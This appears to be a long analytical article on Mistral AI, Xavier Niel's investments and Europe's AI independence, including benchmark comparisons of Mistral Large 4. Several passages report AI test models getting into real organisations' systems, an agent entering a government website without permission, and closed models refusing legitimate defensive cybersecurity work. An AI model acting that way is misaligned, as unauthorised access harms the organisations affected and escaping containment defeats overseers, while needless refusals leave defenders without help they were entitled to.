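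The American companies give different reasons. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, because he thought "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. In January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI systems and of people using them to create biological weapons. In September Amodei urged AI laboratories to improve their models more slowly.

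Others besides Mensch doubt OpenAI's and Anthropic's motives. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to sideline competitors, and that LeCun has argued along similar lines. Both companies had announced in early June that they had filed preliminary papers for a stock-market listing. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of the industry, thought their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing".

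The charge has some merit when applied to laws, because compliance has fixed costs that a company with tens of billions in the bank can bear more easily than a smaller one. It is less convincing against Amodei's call for a slowdown. If only the leading laboratories slowed down, Mistral would find it easier to catch up.

The dangers were also less hypothetical by the autumn. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents where Claude models that it was testing got onto the internet and into real organisations' systems, and that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards. A company that only wanted publicity from its warnings would have had good reason to release the model anyway.

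Mensch changed his emphasis the next day, telling CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He said that agents with many tools can do unexpected things, so companies need systems to contain them. In June he had accused his rivals of exaggerating the danger, rather than of failing to control it. The two criticisms are compatible if Mensch thinks the real danger lies in badly supervised agents and that better supervision will deal with it without a slowdown. Mistral provides its business customers with systems for monitoring agents and has no plans to slow down, so he also has a commercial interest in that view.

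Mensch's charges against OpenAI and Anthropic are not reliable evidence of what Niel thinks of either company's motives. Niel does have a financial interest in Mistral's side of this dispute, and his reported disbelief in Silicon Valley's prophecies sounds a little like what Mensch says.

### ByteDance, KKR and Le Monde

Niel's other roles and investments are in tension with his case for European independence. In September 2024, the same month he warned Wired about museums, he joined the five-person board of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. He is the board's only European member. He also sits on the board of KKR, an American private equity firm, and has stakes in Uber, Airbnb and Square.

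ByteDance is the hardest of these to explain, because it develops its own AI models. Five months after joining its board, Niel told the Paris conference that he didn't want European children to depend on Chinese or American models. The EU had also worried about ByteDance and young users. TikTok permanently withdrew a TikTok Lite feature in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos, after Brussels opened an investigation into "serious risks to the mental health of users", European Newsroom reported in its article on Niel's appointment.

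Niel also owns a stake in Le Monde, which reportedly has an agreement with OpenAI. A newspaper's managers negotiate such contracts, so any such deal would be weak evidence of one shareholder's opinion of OpenAI. Niel's own dealings are better evidence. Walt reports that on the night of a Station F event in February 2025, he escorted Altman and President Macron into the building as his guests.

Niel's comments suggest he thinks Europe needs foreign partners. He told Walt that European innovators should be free to work with companies around the world, and that he wanted "more investors coming from all over the world". He sees no conflict between that and reducing Europe's dependence on American cloud services. A French startup with American shareholders can still decide what to build, but one that runs entirely on an American company's computers risks having its supplier raise prices or cut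 it off.

Niel defended much the same distinction before the deputies. He said that no country is self-sufficient in technology and that Europe should aim for balance. He noted that the National Assembly itself used Zoom, an American video service, which he considered a problem only if Europeans had no alternative and Americans had no need of European tools. He also argued that foreign money needn't mean foreign control, since Mark Zuckerberg owned only 21% of Facebook and nobody doubted that he ran it. But he did see a drawback in American investment, because when a French startup with American investors succeeds, it makes American pensioners richer.

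This is a reasonable defence of foreign investment in Mistral and of Niel's seat on KKR's board, but a weaker one of his seat on ByteDance's. A director has a duty to act in the company's interests, and ByteDance's interests include selling AI to people who might otherwise use a European model. Niel may be sincere about European independence and still have to put it aside at ByteDance's board meetings.

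## Has Mistral become a European answer to OpenAI?

Mistral is the closest thing Europe has to OpenAI, but its best model scores far below the leading American systems and below several Chinese ones. The company now puts much of its effort into selling computing power and business software to customers who worry about depending on the United States. That is more promising than competing with ChatGPT, although Mistral itself depends on American chips and has many American shareholders.

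### How good is Mistral Large 4?

Mistral released a public preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model has about 1 trillion parameters, or weights, but uses only a small part of them at a time. Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that the model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through 4 of its 128 "experts" and one that every token shares. This leaves 49 billion parameters active, or 52 billion counting the layers that convert text into numbers and back.

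Each token therefore takes roughly 5% of the computation it would take if every parameter were active. But the machine still has to hold the whole model in memory. At one byte per parameter, that takes about 1,000 gigabytes, so a customer needs a server with many AI chips to run Large 4.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs an independent index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Most of the current version uses private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test. These scores are from that version's launch on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), except for Mistral's, which come from Artificial Analysis' late-November page *Mistral*.

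| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | US | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | US | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | US | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | France | 5 |

Artificial Analysis made small changes to the index between the two dates, so a difference of a point or two means little. Those changes are much too small to account for Mistral's 32-point gap to the leader. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, scored 36 in October.

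Mistral's score did rise sharply, from 5 points to 26. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the preview scored 38 on the previous, easier version of the index. The preview scores 25 on the new version, so the 38 in early press reports is not comparable with the figures above.

Large 4 is also more expensive to use than its token prices suggest. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, but the model uses so many tokens that an average task on the index costs $2.06. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October at $1.27 a task. Large 4 is at least cheaper than the preview, which cost $4.21 a task. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) had called running costs its biggest weakness.

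### Mistral's coding and cybersecurity claims

Mistral makes its boldest claims about programming, calling Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It has some evidence for this. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mistral reports a score of 41%, against 40% for GLM-5.3 and 21% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Three weeks of further reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback, had raised Large 4's score from 28%.

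But two days before Mistral published its weights, Artificial Analysis reported that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model it tested. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so Mistral could leave it out of a comparison of open models. By 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) included Kimi K3.1 Pro among them. Mistral therefore led open models on that test for a few weeks at most.

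Mistral also published a blind comparison in which human graders chose between two models' answers to programming requests. The graders preferred Large 4 to both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 64% of the time, but preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time.

The cybersecurity claim is weaker. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Yet Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests how well models find, reproduce and repair software flaws, shows Large 4 at 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%.

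Large 4 does have the highest score of any model, 82%, on the part of that index that involves reproducing a real flaw and then patching it. Maier points out that several leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score close to zero there because they refuse the task. Their low scores result from their developers' safety rules and are a poor measure of what the models could do.

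AI models that refuse cybersecurity requests can hinder defenders. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work. They switched to an open model from Z.ai, Nolan reports. Mistral wants Large 4 to help defenders in such cases while still refusing to help attackers, and says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests.

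That percentage applies to the model as Mistral released it, before anyone retrains it to remove the safeguards. Mistral tested the preview with government authorities and security companies for about three weeks before releasing the weights, and it keeps a less restricted version for partners it has vetted. Those precautions are sensible, but the risk from an altered copy depends on how much harm a model with these skills can do, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

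### Does Mistral put France third in the world?

On the day of the preview, the magazine Le Grand Continent announced that Mistral had moved France into third place in AI, behind the United States and China. The ranking, in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026), compares the power of each country's AI models, not its research, investment, computing capacity or use of AI. The article itself called Mistral's publicity more spectacular than the technical side.

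The claim is probably right on those terms. Downing also described Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China. But ranking by country makes Mistral look stronger, because it groups all American developers into one place and all Chinese developers into another. Maier found that Large 4 ranked tenth of 23 models in an Artificial Analysis comparison in November.

France is a distant third. Its best model is about 20 points behind China's, which was 12 points behind America's in October.

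Mistral made a different comparison at the preview, saying that Large 4 significantly outperformed any open-weight model from the US or Europe. That claim may already be out of date. Raschka measured how many days open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and his December figures include Amazon's Ergo, at 177 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93. If Ergo scores above Large 4, as its place in that comparison suggests, Mistral had the best Western open-weight model for about five weeks.

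### From a chatbot to data centres

OpenAI became famous through ChatGPT. Mistral also built a chatbot, Le Chat, but has increasingly turned to companies and governments. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) explains why a good model is only part of what a large organisation buys. Before a bank or factory can use a model, somebody has to connect it to the databases, control who can see what, monitor the answers and guarantee that the service stays available. Mistral has built tools for this work, along with programming assistants and agents.

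Mistral has also moved into infrastructure. In June 2025 it presented Mistral Compute, a computing service that puts it in the same business as Niel's Scaleway. On its website, it now offers computing power alongside its models and addresses customers by industry: energy, manufacturing, finance, the public sector and, since October, cybersecurity. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes Mistral as trying to secure several sources of income, partly through acquisitions. Mistral has bought the startup Emmi AI as part of a turn towards industrial engineering.

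Mistral gives away the weights of its best model, Large 4, so it has to charge for something else. The licence lets companies download, modify and use the model commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Without that condition, a large cloud provider could host Large 4 and keep all the revenue.

Customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", Stock told Fortune. They fear that a supplier could cut off their access to a closed model. This happened in June 2026, when an American export-control order forced Anthropic to close off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The interruption, which strengthened Mistral's case, lasted nearly three weeks according to Nolan. Agence France-Presse, in eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project': CEO* (2026), puts it at two weeks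 and says that the measure applied to all foreign countries.

Mistral can also appeal to customers outside Europe. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works for the US government, tested Large 4 on finding security flaws in source code. It said on Mistral's website that the model detected as many as other frontier cyber models, and it praised the option of running Large 4 where clients have strict rules about the location of their data. An endorsement published by the supplier is hardly neutral, but it does show interest from the American market.

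Mistral faces strong competition from Chinese and American companies. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also publish weights, so FrenchWeb argues that openness alone no longer sets Mistral apart. American companies are getting their models into the software that offices already use. On the day Mistral presented Large 4, OpenAI announced a wider partnership with Atlassian, whose products many teams use to plan and track their work. Customers who get GPT-6 inside a familiar program may never compare it with other models.

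FW.MEDIA notes that, for its data centres, Mistral now has to find land, secure electricity, keep thousands of chips running and replace them before they become too old. A research laboratory that rents computing power can leave most of this to the provider. If demand is lower than expected, Mistral will own expensive equipment that loses value every year.

Investors seem to accept the risk. Mistral's valuation rose by about 80% between September 2025 and September 2026, but part of that increase was new cash the company raised. FW.MEDIA calculates that the existing shares gained about 54%. That gain reflects what investors expect Mistral to earn, and whether they are right depends on its sales.

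### Is a few hundred million euros enough?

Niel said in November 2024 that a few hundred million euros could create "big things". Mistral had raised €1.09 billion by then. Its five funding rounds now total nearly €5.8 billion, including €132 million of debt in 2024 but excluding any separate borrowing for data centres. If "a few hundred million" means €300 million to €500 million, Mistral has raised about 12 to 19 times as much.

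Niel's estimate looks more accurate as a claim about starting a company. Mistral had raised €490 million by the end of 2023, and investors valued it at €5.8 billion the following June, which makes it big by most standards.

The training of Large 4 itself was surprisingly modest. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral used 4,000 Nvidia chips for roughly two months. Maier gives 3,800. Taking the higher number and 60 days:

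4,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 5.76 million chip-hours

At a hypothetical rental price of €4 an hour for each chip, the run would have cost about €23 million. This excludes the later reinforcement learning, failed experiments, data and salaries, which can cost far more than the main run. A company with a few hundred million euros could still afford to train such a model, but it could hardly afford to do so repeatedly, build data centres and serve customers around the world while its competitors do the same with much more money.

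La Rochebrochard of Kima Ventures warned that Mistral would be "doomed" without a leaner approach than its richer rivals. Mistral has taken that approach in training. Stock said that the company's cluster in France draws 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Niel's group has secured a grid connection with 70 times that capacity for its planned data centre at Montereau. Mistral also says that Large 4 needs 47% fewer tokens than GLM-5.3 for the average coding task.

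Efficiency has made Mistral's models competitive with some Chinese models, but they still trail the American ones. Rivals can copy efficient methods and apply them with more chips, so the advantage may not last. The €3 billion round suggests that Mistral no longer thinks efficiency is enough. FW.MEDIA says the round is still far smaller than the sums the leading American laboratories have raised.

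Mensch has warned French deputies that Europe has about two years, and Niel has given a similarly short timeframe. If they are right, Mistral has a reason to spend quickly, even at the risk of buying chips before it has customers for them. If Europe has longer, La Rochebrochard's approach would make more sense.

### How independent is Mistral?

Mistral's investors come from many countries. South Korea's Samsung led the September 2026 round, and the American firms Advent and BlackRock joined it. Existing shareholders that bought more include the American companies Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Salesforce Ventures. European investors include ASML, Bpifrance, the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

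None of the 2026 buyers can have gained much power through that round alone, because all the new shares together made up about 14% of the company and Samsung bought only some of them. ASML's stake of about 11% from 2025 would have fallen to around 9.5% if it had bought nothing. It did buy shares in the round, so it may well have kept most of its position.

These percentages don't show who controls Mistral. Founders can keep control with a minority stake if their shares carry extra votes, and investors can negotiate vetoes over a sale or a change of strategy. Mensch still runs the company, but the published lists of investors don't include voting rights, and it isn't public whether he and his co-founders could outvote everyone else.

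Takeover talk about Mistral has faded since early 2025, and fewer companies could afford it at a valuation of €21 billion. Mensch has become more definite about a stock market listing. In November 2026 he said that Europe was the "natural place" for one and that Mistral was "definitely getting ready for it", though it would not list that year. After a listing, anyone could buy shares, which would make the founders' voting rights more important.

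Mistral's reliance on Nvidia is a more immediate problem than its shareholders. It trained Large 4 on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is also an investor, so some of Nvidia's money presumably comes back as orders. The American government, which suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models, could restrict exports of chips too. The effect would be slower, because chips already in a French data centre would go on working, whereas a bank that reaches a closed model over the internet can lose it overnight. Mistral would have time to look for other suppliers, although it would struggle to train larger models in the meantime.

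Mistral also reached an agreement in July 2026 with Microsoft, which was already an investor. Working with a large American cloud company needn't make Mistral's customers dependent on it if they can move the same model elsewhere, which open weights allow them to do.

They also protect customers against changes at Mistral itself. If an American company bought Mistral tomorrow, a bank with Large 4 on its own servers would still have a working model. But the bank would have no guarantee of a successor, and a model ranked tenth in November 2026 will not stay useful for long unless it is replaced. European independence therefore depends on Mistral continuing to train and publish new models.

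Chinese open-weight models offer the same protection against a sudden cut-off as Mistral's, and the best of them are stronger. Stock gave two reasons to avoid them: China might restrict exports of future models, and a developer could adjust a model to leak a company's secrets. The first is a fair worry about later versions, but not about weights that a customer already has. The second is possible in principle with a model from any country. Customers therefore have to decide which developer to trust, and a European company has an advantage with European customers because it answers to European courts.

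### Is Mistral Macron's project?

President Emmanuel Macron has promoted Mistral at home and abroad as proof that France can produce important technology companies. FrenchWeb writes that he made it the symbol of French innovation when it was too young for the role, and that critics pointed to the gap between the political rhetoric and reality.

Mensch faced the criticism directly on 17 November 2026, at a conference in California organised by the news company Semafor. The moderator called the company "sort of a personal project of Macron's" and asked what would happen to it if the far-right politician Marine Le Pen, who was leading the polls, won the presidential election in April 2027. "We are not a personal project of Macron," Mensch replied. He said the founders had happened to create a fast-growing company while Macron was president. He added that Macron had been "very helpful", in the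 same way that the American president promotes American technology.

Mensch has the stronger argument about Mistral's origins. Three researchers founded the company, and the American venture firm Lightspeed led its seed round. But Mistral had close ties to the state from the start, through the former minister Cédric O and funding from Bpifrance, and the government still holds an indirect stake. Macron's support also helped in a way that Lightspeed's money could not, since ministries and state-owned companies are natural customers for a French AI supplier.

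Mensch expects that support to outlast Macron because politicians of all sides have realised how important AI is. This is plausible, since a nationalist president would have her own reasons to prefer a French supplier to an American one, and every candidate can cite the interruption of Anthropic's service in June. But Mensch had met some of the candidates and said that many were "not technical" and would need to become more so, because the next president faces "five years of very technical discussions".
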